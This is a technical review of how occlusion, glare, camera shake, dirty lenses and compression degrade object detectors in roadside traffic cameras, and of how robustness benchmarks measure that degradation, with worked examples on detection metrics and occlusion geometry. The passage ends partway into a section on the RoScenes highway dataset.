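# How occlusion, glare, camera shake and dirty lenses degrade vision models in roadside surveillance

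## What roadside vision models do and why degraded images cause errors

Roadside surveillance cameras film traffic from poles, gantries and overpasses. Road agencies installed many of them so that control-room staff could watch the road. They now also feed the video to neural networks trained on labelled images to pick out vehicles and people in new ones. These models detect road users, track them from frame to frame, locate them on the road and read number plates. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), cameras are the default sensor for this work at intersections because they are inexpensive and suit object recognition, and the quality of their data limits everything that later steps can compute from it.

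A degradation is any physical condition that makes an image worse than the training images or just different from them. Azfar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning based Computer Vision Methods for Complex Traffic Environments Perception*, reviewed more than 200 papers and listed the degradations that affect traffic cameras: irregular lighting, occlusion (one object hiding another), widely varying mounting angles, dirt on the lens and shaking in the wind. They found that papers often mentioned these problems, but only a few methods dealt with them and there were even fewer examples in real use.

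### From the scene to the stored image

Some degradations occur before light reaches the camera. A truck hides the car behind it, a low sun casts hard shadows, or the camera is placed where it sees vehicles from an unusual angle. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security in vehicle camera systems, states that sunbeams, shadows and weather act on the physical scene and affect every later layer of processing.

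The light then passes through the window of the camera housing and the lens, where dirt and water can interfere with it. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey covering cameras at railway crossings, describes several effects on the image. Raindrops on the lens change the focus and blur parts of the image. Snow and ice can block the view completely, and fog leaves condensation on the glass. At night, particles in the air also scatter light back towards the camera, which covers the image with a pale haze.

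Each pixel of a camera's sensor collects light for a set exposure time and can register only a limited amount. Suppose the camera stores brightness from 0 to 255, and a sunlit license plate would need 900 for its background and 300 for its letters. The camera stores 255 for both, an effect called saturation, and the letters vanish. With a quarter of the exposure time, the values would be 225 and 75, and the plate would be legible. But automatic exposure control sets one exposure time for the whole frame, and an exposure short enough for the plate may leave a pedestrian in the shade almost black.

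In the dark, the control lengthens the exposure instead, which causes motion blur. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, roughly half the width of a European plate, but only 1.4 cm in a thousandth. Camera shake during the exposure blurs stationary things too, such as parked cars and road markings. Many sensors read out their pixels line by line, so a camera that moves during the readout can bend straight edges in the image.

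Assigning each degradation to one step is a simplification. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the causes of perception failure into the camera, the environment and the target. It treats glare as a product of their interaction, in which sunlight shines into the camera and saturates the image, making other vehicles harder to detect.

An image signal processor next turns the raw sensor values into a picture. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists the usual stages, including noise removal, demosaicing (working out full colour for every pixel), tone mapping (adjusting the range of brightness) and compression. Compression itself degrades the image. In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) encoded 50 surveillance videos at five compression levels of the common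 H.264 standard and ran the detector YOLOv5 on the results. Raising the setting from 22 to 37, which makes files smaller, did not harm detection. Stronger compression did, especially in complex scenes with poor light and fast-moving targets. Those scenes have often already lost detail at the sensor, and compression removes more.

### From the image to a count, a position or a plate number

In New York City, for example, Zuo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected snapshots from 936 public traffic cameras for *Scaling Traffic Insights with AI and Language Model-Powered Camera Systems*. Each camera supplies a picture only 240 pixels high every two to seven seconds. A detector from the YOLO family processes each snapshot and outputs a box (four coordinates), a class such as car or truck, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every object it detects. The system discards boxes that score below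 0.35 and counts the rest.

The confidence score usually combines two numbers. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the box contains any object, multiplied by the probability of the predicted class. A detector can produce thousands of overlapping boxes for one image, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group. The cut-off then removes any remaining boxes with low scores.

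Mild degradation can cause an outright error if it pushes a detection's score below the cut-off. A car that scores 0.50 through clean glass and 0.30 through dirty glass drops out of the New York count, although the detector still produced a box for it. Poor images also do not reliably lead to low scores. Zouzou and colleagues, who study aircraft landing, warn that confidence scores often overstate or understate the true uncertainty and carry no statistical guarantee.

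In video, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into paths. A common design predicts where each known vehicle should appear next and matches the predictions to the new boxes. If a car disappears behind a bus and comes out again, the tracker may treat it as a new vehicle, and Azfar and colleagues note that this spoils its trajectory. Such mistakes also affect counts based on tracks. In their survey *Vision Technologies with Applications in Traffic Surveillance Systems*, since extended to include work from 2025, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that missed detections directly cause counting errors and that swapped identities in dense traffic can add large discrepancies.

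Many methods need the camera's calibrated position and aim to place a vehicle on the road in three dimensions, so even a sharp image can give a wrong location after the camera has moved. Plate reading needs fine detail in a very small area, so a blur that leaves the car easy to detect may make its plate unreadable.

### Scoring a detector

Evaluators compare the predicted boxes with hand-drawn ones. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If the hand-drawn box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the two share 4,000 pixels and cover 6,000, for an IoU of 0.67. A prediction normally counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU passes a threshold, often 0.5. The same error in pixels lowers the IoU far more for a small object. A sideways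 shift of 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.92 for a car 100 pixels wide, but only 0.5 for a distant car 12 pixels wide.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Take a frame with four cars, in which a detector outputs five boxes. Evaluators rank the boxes by confidence and recompute both measures after each one:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
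|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, each level of recall receives the best precision available at that level or any higher one. Here that is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero, because the detector never finds the fourth car. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. (An older method, which averages eleven points on the curve, gives 0.68.)

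Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes. A detector with an AP of 0.69 for cars and 0.41 for pedestrians, its only two classes, would have an mAP of 0.55. mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher. The New York detector reached an mAP@50 of 0.788.

AP can stay the same even when a deployed system finds fewer cars. If dirt on the window halved all five scores in the table, their order would not change, and neither would the AP, as long as the evaluation kept low-scoring boxes. But a system with a cut-off of 0.35 would keep three boxes instead of five and find two cars instead of three. Counts can also mislead, because false boxes and missed cars cancel out. Without the dirt, the detector reports five cars where there are four, which looks like one mistake but is actually two false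 boxes and one missed car.

### Missing information and unused information

Standard training methods assume that the images a model processes in use come from the same statistical distribution as its training images. Azfar and colleagues observe that differences between the two, called domain shift, often break this assumption in practice. Image degradation is a frequent cause of domain shift. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, a 2026 study of driving scenes rather than roadside ones, found that a detector that was reliable on clear days detected fewer objects in fog, though it still found large vehicles. The detector was least stable at night.

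Accuracy can fall in this way either because the image lacks the information a model needs or because the model fails to use information that is there. In the saturated plate, the letters and the background have the same stored value, so no model can recover the text from that frame. By contrast, a detector may miss a sharp, well-lit car seen from steeply above because its training images showed cars from street level. *2.5D Object Detection for Intelligent Roadside Infrastructure* (2025) reports this weakness in 3D detectors, which often fail at the elevated angles of roadside cameras even when they perform well with sensors on vehicles.

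Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the theory behind this distinction to deep learning for images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the observation and remains however much data one collects, from epistemic uncertainty, which reflects the model's ignorance and shrinks with enough data. In their street scenes, aleatoric uncertainty rose at the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. In one case where the model missed a footpath, only epistemic uncertainty rose. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, notes that reducing aleatoric uncertainty takes more or better measurements of each case rather than more training examples. For a road agency, that could mean a shorter exposure, a clean camera window or a second sensor. An extra measurement can also increase epistemic uncertainty,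 because the model has to learn what the new input means.

Two roadside results fit this account. Zuo and colleagues trained their New York detector first on drone footage and then on 5,456 labelled images from local traffic cameras. The local images improved accuracy for every class, especially bicycles and trucks, as one would expect if the first model had failed to use information present in the images. O'Byrne and colleagues retrained YOLOv5 on compressed video, but this raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by at most 1% on highly compressed footage, because heavy compression had left little detail for the model to learn from.

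Most degraded images both lose information and look unlike the training data. A night frame, for example, contains noise that obscures detail and also differs from daytime training images. Training can also teach a model to infer what it cannot see. Cars are similar enough that a model can infer the half hidden behind a van from the visible half, but a hidden character on a number plate is much harder to infer from the others. The amount of accuracy recovered by training on degraded images is therefore a useful clue to how much of the error came from lost information and how much from unfamiliar images, though a poor result may also mean that the training was inadequate.

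### How roadside cameras differ from cameras on vehicles

Much of the research on degraded images uses cameras on vehicles, so its findings apply only partly to roadside cameras. *Real-time Full-stack Traffic Scene Perception for Autonomous Driving with Roadside Cameras* (2022) noted that most 3D detection work for autonomous driving dealt only with on-board perception.

A high viewpoint lets the camera see over much of the traffic. According to *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), roadside sensors resist occlusion better and provide broader, steadier coverage. But their longer range makes depth harder to estimate, and methods designed for vehicles become progressively less effective, according to *HeightFormer* (2025).

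A roadside camera also films nearly the same background for years. *SGV3D* (2024) found that detectors trained on such images overfit to the background and camera pose, and do worse at new scenes. Roadside cameras vary in rotation and in position relative to the ground, as *MOSE* (2024) points out, whereas a carmaker can mount the same camera in the same place on every car.

Sources disagree on how much a fixed mounting helps. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception* holds that it minimises calibration errors that arise in motion. *RoCo-Sim* (2025) argues that a camera's position and orientation are hard to establish in the first place and drift as its mounting shifts, so cameras need frequent recalibration. The first claim can hold over seconds and the second over months. In New York, only somewhat more than half of the cameras kept a fixed viewpoint, because operators turn and zoom many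 of them.

Roadside cameras are exposed to the weather all year, and crews rarely visit them. A maintenance schedule from the Western Transportation Institute calls for camera inspection, lens cleaning and an alignment test every six months. The City of Toronto's *Maintenance Recommendation for RESCU CCTV Cameras* (2012) recommends that crews clean the dome inside and out, remove moisture, and look for damage by insects and lightning. Between visits, a spot of mud on the camera can obscure the same few metres of lane for months. Every vehicle in that lane passes behind it at the same place, so the error does not average out over a day of traffic.

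### What has changed since 2022

The models have improved a great deal. Zhou and colleagues describe a move from older convolutional networks, which mainly pick up local patterns, to transformers, which relate distant parts of an image. On Rope3D, a large set of roadside images, they list 3D detection scores ranging from 59.78% AP for MonoFlex to 92.45% for the newer MonoUNI. But they still list "perceptual data degradation" first among five remaining limitations. Dense traffic, darkness and bad weather still cause frequent false and missed detections.

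Zhou and colleagues place much of their hope in foundation models, very large networks trained on broad collections of data, which can adapt to a new site or an unfamiliar type of vehicle with few or no labelled examples. These models would help where the image holds information that today's detectors fail to use, but a saturated plate would stay unreadable.

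## How robustness to degraded images is tested

Researchers usually test robustness by taking a test set of good images whose objects already have hand-drawn boxes, degrading every image with software, and comparing the detector's scores on the altered and original images. An artificial degradation, such as simulated fog or blur, is called a corruption, and most corruptions come in five severity levels from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The altered images normally don't need new labels, because an effect like artificial fog makes a car fainter but does not move it. Real foggy or muddy footage does need new labels, and the annotators may be unable to see the same cars that the detector misses.

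### How software imitates a degradation

Most corruptions need only a few lines of code. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text together, creates glare by picking a random point in the image and brightening the pixels around it:

new value = clip(old value + α × 255 × exp(−d² / 2r²), 0, 255)

Here d is the pixel's distance from the chosen point, r is a radius between 150 and 300 pixels, and α is a strength between 1.0 and 1.5. The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 255. With α at 1.0, a pixel with a value of 100 rises to almost 255 at distance r, so practically no detail remains there. At distance 2r, the same pixel value rises only to about 135.

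To simulate motion blur, the same study replaces each pixel with the average of 15 to 34 consecutive pixels in its row. To simulate lens occlusion, it heavily blurs the image inside two to four randomly placed ellipses and leaves the rest sharp.

### Scoring the result

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, defined the two usual measures. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the score over the severity levels of each corruption and then over the corruptions:

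mPC = (1/C) Σ_c [(1/S) Σ_s P(c, s)]

P(c, s) is the detector's score, normally AP, under corruption c at severity level s. C is the number of corruptions and S the number of levels. Dividing mPC by the score on the clean images gives the retained performance:

retained performance = mPC / P(clean)

A detector with a clean AP of 60 (on a scale from 0 to 100) and a mean corrupted AP of 36 retains 36/60, or 60%. That figure could describe either of these two invented detectors, both with a clean AP of 60:

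| | Noise | Motion blur | Snow | Fog | Compression | Mean | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 60% |
| Detector B | 44 | 4 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 36 | 60% |

The better detector for a camera on a solid concrete building can be almost useless on a pole that sways in the wind. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) found differences this large between conditions in *AegisBench*, which tested three detectors on drone images of people in need of rescue. On one of the two datasets, each detector lost at most 11% of its recall under artificial rain but all of it under the strongest artificial darkness.

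One remedy is to publish the score for each corruption separately. Another is to report the worst score beside the mean, as *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) does at a fixed severity level. This would show that detector A's worst score is 36 and detector B's is only 4.

Retained performance can also mislead because it is a ratio, so a detector can improve it by getting worse on clean images. Michaelis and colleagues trained the detector Faster R-CNN on photographs that they had repainted with the textures of random paintings. Its retained performance on everyday photographs rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, even though its clean AP fell from 36.3 to 21.5 and its mean corrupted AP from 18.2 to 14.1. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) uses the difference between the two scores instead of the ratio, but a difference doesn't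 show the starting score. A fall from 60 to 36 and a fall from 30 to 6 are both 24 points, although the second detector has lost four fifths of its performance.

Measures based on AP also don't show the effect of a deployed system's confidence cut-off. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore chose one cut-off for each detector on clean images, kept it for every corruption, and reported recall at that cut-off alongside mAP. Retuning it for each corruption would have measured a best case that operators don't get in the field.

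### From ImageNet-C to current detectors

The procedure comes from image classification, in which a model names the main object in a picture. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a version of a standard classification test set with 15 corruptions at five severity levels. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. Michaelis and colleagues applied them to three detection datasets in the same year. Faster R-CNN retained 60.4% of its performance on the fairly simple photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50.2% on the everyday scenes of COCO, and 33.4% on Cityscapes, which shows streets from a moving car and contains many small objects. Roadside images also contain many small objects, so results on COCO may overstate a model's robustness on them.

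They also barred training on the 15 test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model copes with changes it has not seen. They supplied four others for use during development. Training on the test corruptions can raise a model's score. In *COD10K-C*, a benchmark for finding camouflaged animals and other objects, Sayem (2026) trained a model on the same eight corruption types that he later used to test it. The model retained 92.3% of its clean score, compared with 86.5% without that training.

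Newer detectors score higher on clean images, but they still lose a great deal. The table compares results on the corrupted version of COCO from 2019 and 2026:

| Detector | Source | Clean AP | Mean corrupted AP | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Michaelis and colleagues | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | Michaelis and colleagues | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) | 37.6 | 17.5 | 47% |
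| YOLOv5s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 39.8 | 19.9 | 50% |
| YOLOv8s | *Suppress and Diversify* | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% |

The high figure for Hybrid Task Cascade in 2019 is partly due to its network being much larger than those of the small YOLO models. Within the Faster R-CNN family, Michaelis and colleagues found that retained performance rose from 50.2% to 56.6% as they enlarged the part of the network that extracts image features. More elaborate components after that stage helped little, which suggests that they do not recover information lost earlier in the network.

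More recent detectors show the same pattern. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer RT-DETR on COCO images with mixed corruptions. The mAP of all four fell steadily as severity rose, and for YOLOv10 the size of the drop varied widely between corruptions. The researchers also warn that a badly degraded image often yields few boxes or none. An operator relying on the detector's output can't distinguish such a frame from one of an empty road.

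### A test on surveillance video

Few of these benchmarks use fixed cameras. An exception is *OD-VIRAT* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a detection dataset built from videos of streets, car parks and construction sites. Stationary cameras, mostly on top of buildings, filmed the videos in daylight. The smaller version has 19,860 images with boxes around people, cars, other vehicles, bicycles and carried objects.

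Ullah and colleagues trained five families of detectors on it: RTMDet, YOLOX, RetinaNet, DETR and Deformable DETR. They then corrupted the 2,786 test images with Gaussian noise (random variation in every pixel), motion blur, snow and elastic transform, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Each corruption had five severity levels. The table gives the mAP@50:95 of selected models, with the retained performance worked out from their scores:

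| Detector | Clean mAP | Mean corrupted mAP | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTMDet Tiny | 27.1 | 13.6 | 50% |
| RTMDet Large | 59.2 | 47.0 | 79% |
| YOLOX Nano | 31.2 | 15.7 | 50% |
| YOLOX Large | 52.9 | 41.1 | 78% |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-101) | 70.8 | 44.8 | 63% |
| DETR (ResNet-101) | 53.3 | 34.3 | 64% |
| Deformable DETR (ResNet-50) | 71.6 | 38.6 | 54% |
| Deformable DETR, two-stage (ResNet-50) | 75.0 | 49.0 | 65% |

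Two-stage Deformable DETR was the best detector on both clean and corrupted images, but its lead over RTMDet Large shrank from 15.8 points on clean images to 2.0 on corrupted ones. The smallest RTMDet and YOLOX models lost half their performance on corrupted images, while the largest lost about a fifth. This is a concern for roadside systems that run small models on cheap hardware beside the camera.

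Some large drops in accuracy don't show up in the averages. According to the appendix, RTMDet's mAP under motion blur was about a third as high at severity 5 as at severity 1. RetinaNet had a similar loss under both noise and motion blur, and DETR's mAP fell below 10 with either one at severity 5.

These results are closer to roadside conditions than those from COCO or from moving cars, but they cover only part of the problem. The test images come from scenes that also appear in the training set, so the scores do not include the effect of moving to a new site. The tests also leave out night scenes, glare and dirt. Motion blur imitates shake within one exposure, but not a camera that has turned on its mounting, which requires tests with an altered camera pose. The elastic transform has little to do with roads, and it may distort the average for a technical reason described in a 2026 study.

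### What a causal taxonomy finds wrong with the corruption sets

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) examine 59 software operators from three sources. Nineteen follow ImageNet-C, 24 come from research on how people judge image quality, and 16 imitate faults in real cameras, such as a damaged focus motor or a broken sensor. They sort each operator in two ways:

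- by cause, meaning the stage at which the degradation mainly arises: the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing (including compression), or the transfer of data;
- by effect, meaning what it mainly looks like: for example noise, blur, a colour shift, wrong exposure or an obstruction.

The relevant combinations form twelve groups. Here "causal" refers only to where a degradation originates, and the scheme does not estimate the effect of one variable on another.

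Robustness tests separate the cause of blur from its effect because different causes can look alike. An out-of-focus lens, a car moving during the exposure and excessive noise removal can all soften an image. But focus blur depends on distance, motion blur runs in one direction and depends on speed and exposure time, and noise removal often softens the whole frame evenly. A detector that copes with standard Gaussian blur, which spreads every pixel equally in all directions, may still fail on the other kinds. The causes also need different repairs. A road agency would refocus the lens to fix focus blur, shorten the exposure to reduce motion blur and change a software setting to correct excessive noise removal.

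Their sharpest criticism concerns severity levels. Becker and colleagues compared each corrupted image with its clean original using three measures of difference. One of them, LPIPS, uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. These are some of its values for the ImageNet-C family:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
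| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Motion blur | 0.197 | 0.286 | 0.364 | 0.424 | 0.458 |
| Colour saturation | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Elastic transform | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

Elastic transform at level 1 changes the image as much as motion blur at level 4, and the colour saturation corruption is weaker at level 3 than at level 1. Corruptions with the same name can also differ between software versions. Gaussian blur at level 1 has a value of 0.171 in the ImageNet-C version and 0.000, which means the picture is unchanged, in the version from image-quality research. The claim that a detector "withstands level 3" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the software.

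Another defect of elastic transform is that it warps the image without moving the hand-drawn boxes, so a detector can lose marks for correctly locating a displaced car. Elastic transform is one of only four corruptions in OD-VIRAT, so some of the performance drop measured there may come from this scoring error.

Measuring the difference from the clean image makes severity levels easier to interpret, but it does not predict how much a detector's performance will drop. Michaelis and colleagues found a weak tendency for detectors to perform better on corruptions that changed the pixel values more. Fog and brightness alter the whole image but keep its local structure, whereas impulse noise changes a few pixels and greatly reduces performance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that, at their highest severity, artificial smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, yet YOLOv11 detected 39%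 of the people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

The taxonomy also makes gaps in the tests easier to see. None of the 15 original test corruptions simulates a patch of mud on the lens, glare from a low sun, or one vehicle hiding another. The taxonomy groups flicker, jitter and dropped frames separately, but Becker and colleagues processed images one at a time in their experiments, so their results cannot show how these faults affect a tracker.

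### Are artificial degradations good enough?

The main objection to all these tests is that the simulated degradation may not match what real roadside cameras record. Dirt covers only part of an image, whereas a standard blur filter changes every pixel. The glare formula above brightens one region of a finished picture and leaves the rest unchanged, but a real low sun would probably also make the camera's automatic exposure darken the rest of the frame.

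A related complaint is that severity levels have no physical units, so an observer can't tell whether real fog is at level 3. Lengths in pixels don't solve this, because their effect depends on the size of the objects. At the top severity of AegisBench, motion blur is 100 pixels long in the large images of one dataset and 16 pixels long in the small images of the other. Most people in both datasets measure roughly 32 to 96 pixels, so the same severity level makes a person unrecognizable in the first dataset but only softens the outline in the second.

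Better software can partly address this. The blurred ellipses described earlier cover only some of the image, and *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt in patches at three severity levels. Severity can also be set in physical units. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) specifies fog by visibility in metres, rain in millimetres per hour, and motion blur by the camera's speed and the exposure time. The same approach would suit a fixed camera. If a car 4.5 metres long spans 90 pixels from the side, each metre covers 20 pixels. At 50 km/h, the car travels 28 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, which produces a blur of about 6 pixels.

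Hefny and colleagues study SLAM, in which a moving camera maps its surroundings and works out its own position. Their results do not apply directly to roadside detection, but their method could. They search for the point at which a system fails, instead of testing five fixed levels. Suppose a system fails in fog with 10 metres of visibility and works at 20. They test it at 15 metres and, if it works there, at about 12, halving the range each time until it is narrow enough. The transition can be abrupt, so tests at a few fixed levels could easily miss it. In one driving sequence with fog at night, a change of 3 metres in visibility multiplied the position error by about 93.

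The strongest argument for artificial tests is control. Hefny and colleagues point out that a recorded fog sequence contains only that day's fog and may also be darker than the clear sequence it is compared with. Traffic may differ too. Software can apply fog alone, at any strength, to the same vehicles in the same places, then add a second effect to see how the two interact. Real datasets also label conditions loosely. When Michaelis and colleagues tested a detector trained in clear weather on real driving images labelled "rainy", it retained 99.3% of its performance, but many of those images showed only wet roads, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in heavy rain. The same type of detector, trained on daytime images and tested on real night images, retained 71.7%.

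Tests with artificial corruptions are of little use if their results do not carry over to real images, and studies disagree on how well they do. In image classification, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found no artificial corruption that correlated highly with all the natural changes it examined. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested methods on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every method that improved scores on the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C also improved them on these photographs, although some of the same methods failed to help on other real datasets. Both findings can hold because artificial blur can be a fair guide to real blur even if it says little about the effect of a change of location or camera. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also found that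 a set of corruptions chosen to avoid near-duplicates predicted robustness to natural corruptions better, on average, than ImageNet-C did.

Agnihotri and colleagues made the comparison closest to traffic, though they used cameras on vehicles and a different task, segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. They took models trained on clear street scenes and tested them on artificial corruptions at severity 3 and on real images of night, fog, rain and snow. They then calculated a correlation to see whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

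| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions can reliably stand in for real conditions when comparing models overall, but not for every individual condition. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption named after a condition is not necessarily the best predictor of performance in it. The brightness corruption makes images lighter, which may explain why it predicts performance at night so poorly. An agency can use a high correlation to judge which of two models is likely to do better in snow, but not to estimate how many vehicles either will miss.

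Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested whether results from artificially darkened images held for real night images. Their strongest artificial darkness, equivalent to a dim dusk with about a twentieth of the light, reduced the recall of all three detectors to zero. The artificial test predicted this failure correctly, as the detectors found 2 of the 759 people in 300 real night images from drones. Training the detectors on milder artificial darkness raised recall by between 0.06 and 0.19 at the strongest artificial level. The gain did not carry over to the real night images, so testing only on artificial images would have overstated the benefit of the training.

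## Vehicles and people partly hidden from view

Vehicles hide one another from any camera that looks along the road at a shallow angle, and posts, signs and trees hide parts of both vehicles and people. A better camera does not prevent this occlusion. Dirt on the lens can also cover objects, but it stays in one part of the image, while the area hidden by a truck moves with the truck.

### How much road a vehicle hides

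Suppose a camera stands at height H and looks over a vehicle of height h, whose far upper edge is at a horizontal distance d from the pole. The line of sight that just clears this edge meets the road at a distance x behind the vehicle. The line drops by H over the whole distance d + x and by h over the last stretch x. Its slope is constant, so

h / x = H / (d + x), which gives x = d·h / (H − h)

A truck 4 m high and 40 m from a camera on an 8 m pole hides 40 × 4 / 4 = 40 m of the road behind it. From a 12 m pole it hides only 20 m, because the camera is 8 m above the top of the truck instead of 4 m. The hidden length is also proportional to the truck's distance from the camera, so the same truck 80 m from the 8 m pole hides 80 m. A camera no higher than the truck cannot see any of the road behind it.

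The roof of a car in the hidden stretch may still be visible. For a roof 1.5 m above the road, the length over which it is hidden is d·(h − 1.5) / (H − h), or 25 m from the 8 m pole and 12.5 m from the 12 m pole. If cars 4.5 m long queue behind the truck with gaps of 2.5 m, the truck completely hides the first three from the lower camera but only the first from the higher one.

These figures assume a flat road and cars directly behind the truck as seen from the camera. A roadside camera points across the lanes at an angle, so the hidden strip can run into the next lane. The strip also widens with distance, so behind a truck 2.5 m wide, the 40 m strip in the first example is 5 m wide at its far end.

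Geissler, Kohnert and Stolle (2019), in *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving*, used recorded traffic statistics to simulate sensors on the guide posts along one side of a motorway near Munich. The simulation is two-dimensional, so every vehicle hides everything behind it. This is realistic for a sensor on a low post but too pessimistic for a camera on a tall pole. On a quiet Christmas Eve morning, suitable sensors registered up to 99% of the vehicles. In ordinary commuter traffic, sensors needed a long range and a wide field of view to register 95% to 99%. The simulated camera registered any vehicle with a 5 by 5 cm patch in view, but a real detector needs to see much more of the vehicle.

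### How hidden parts cause errors

A detector recognises a car by features such as its wheels, windows, lamps and outline. If another vehicle covers most of these, the detector's confidence score can fall below the cut-off, leaving the car uncounted.

Two vehicles can also be counted as one. *Data collection from highways* (2026) describes a simple counter that detects moving regions in the image rather than recognising vehicles by their appearance. It counted every vehicle in two short clips but reached only 83.3% to 85.6% accuracy on two long surveillance recordings, mainly because vehicles in the same lane touched in the image and produced a single signal. A learned detector can separate such vehicles if enough of each is visible, so these figures do not apply to learned detectors. Still, the gap between the short clips and the long recordings suggests that tests on selected footage can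 overstate accuracy.

When a detector finds a partly hidden car, it often draws the box around the visible part only. Many systems work out a vehicle's position from the bottom edge of its box, on the assumption that it touches the road. If a nearer car hides the lowest metre of the partly hidden car, the edge moves up the image and the system places that car too far away. For a car 40 m from an 8 m pole, the formula above gives an error of 40 × 1 / (8 − 1), or 5.7 m, which is more than the length of the car. At 80 m the error is 11.4 m.

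Non-maximum suppression can delete the box around a car that the detector has found. After keeping a box, it deletes every lower-scoring box of the same class whose IoU with that box exceeds a threshold. This is meant to remove duplicate boxes for the same object, but in a queue, two boxes with a large overlap may show different cars.

Suppose two cars have boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a quarter of its width. Their overlap is 0.75 of one box's area and their union is 1.25 times that box's area, so their IoU is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 deletes the box with the lower score. In general, two equal boxes shifted by a fraction s of their width have an IoU of (1 − s) / (1 + s), so this threshold deletes one whenever s is less than a third. A threshold of 0.7 would keep both cars' boxes, but it would also keep more duplicate boxes around single cars.

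DETR-type detectors normally avoid the step of removing overlapping boxes as duplicates. Their training pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction, so the model learns to output one box per object. Another option is to compare positions on the road instead of boxes in the image, because two cars cannot occupy the same ground even if their images overlap.

*Application of 2D Homography for High Resolution Traffic Data Collection* (2024) reports that counts from traffic camera images were more precise after software warped the images to resemble a view from above. The paper attributes this to reduced partial occlusion. Warping cannot reveal anything that a truck hides, so the gain probably comes from spreading out vehicles that crowd together in the original image.

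In video, occlusion also causes identity errors. A tracker usually keeps predicting the path of a lost vehicle for a short time. If one car hides another close to it, the tracker may attach the visible car's box to the hidden car's path, and the identities swap. In the radar part of the simulation by Geissler and colleagues, tracking helped in commuter traffic because most vehicles reappeared before the tracker stopped predicting their paths.

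Some vehicles stay hidden much longer. Suppose a truck drives towards the 8 m pole and a car follows 15 m behind it at the same speed. The far end of the car's roof is 19.5 m behind the truck, so the camera first sees the car when the back of the truck is about 31 m from the pole. Until then, the tracker has no path for the car that it could continue.

### The most and least occluded highway scenes

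In *RoScenes*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2024) measured how occlusion affects detectors on real roads. They filmed 14 scenes on a ring expressway in Chengdu, China. Each scene covers about 800 m of road, filmed by 6 to 12 cameras mounted more than 10 m up on four to six poles.

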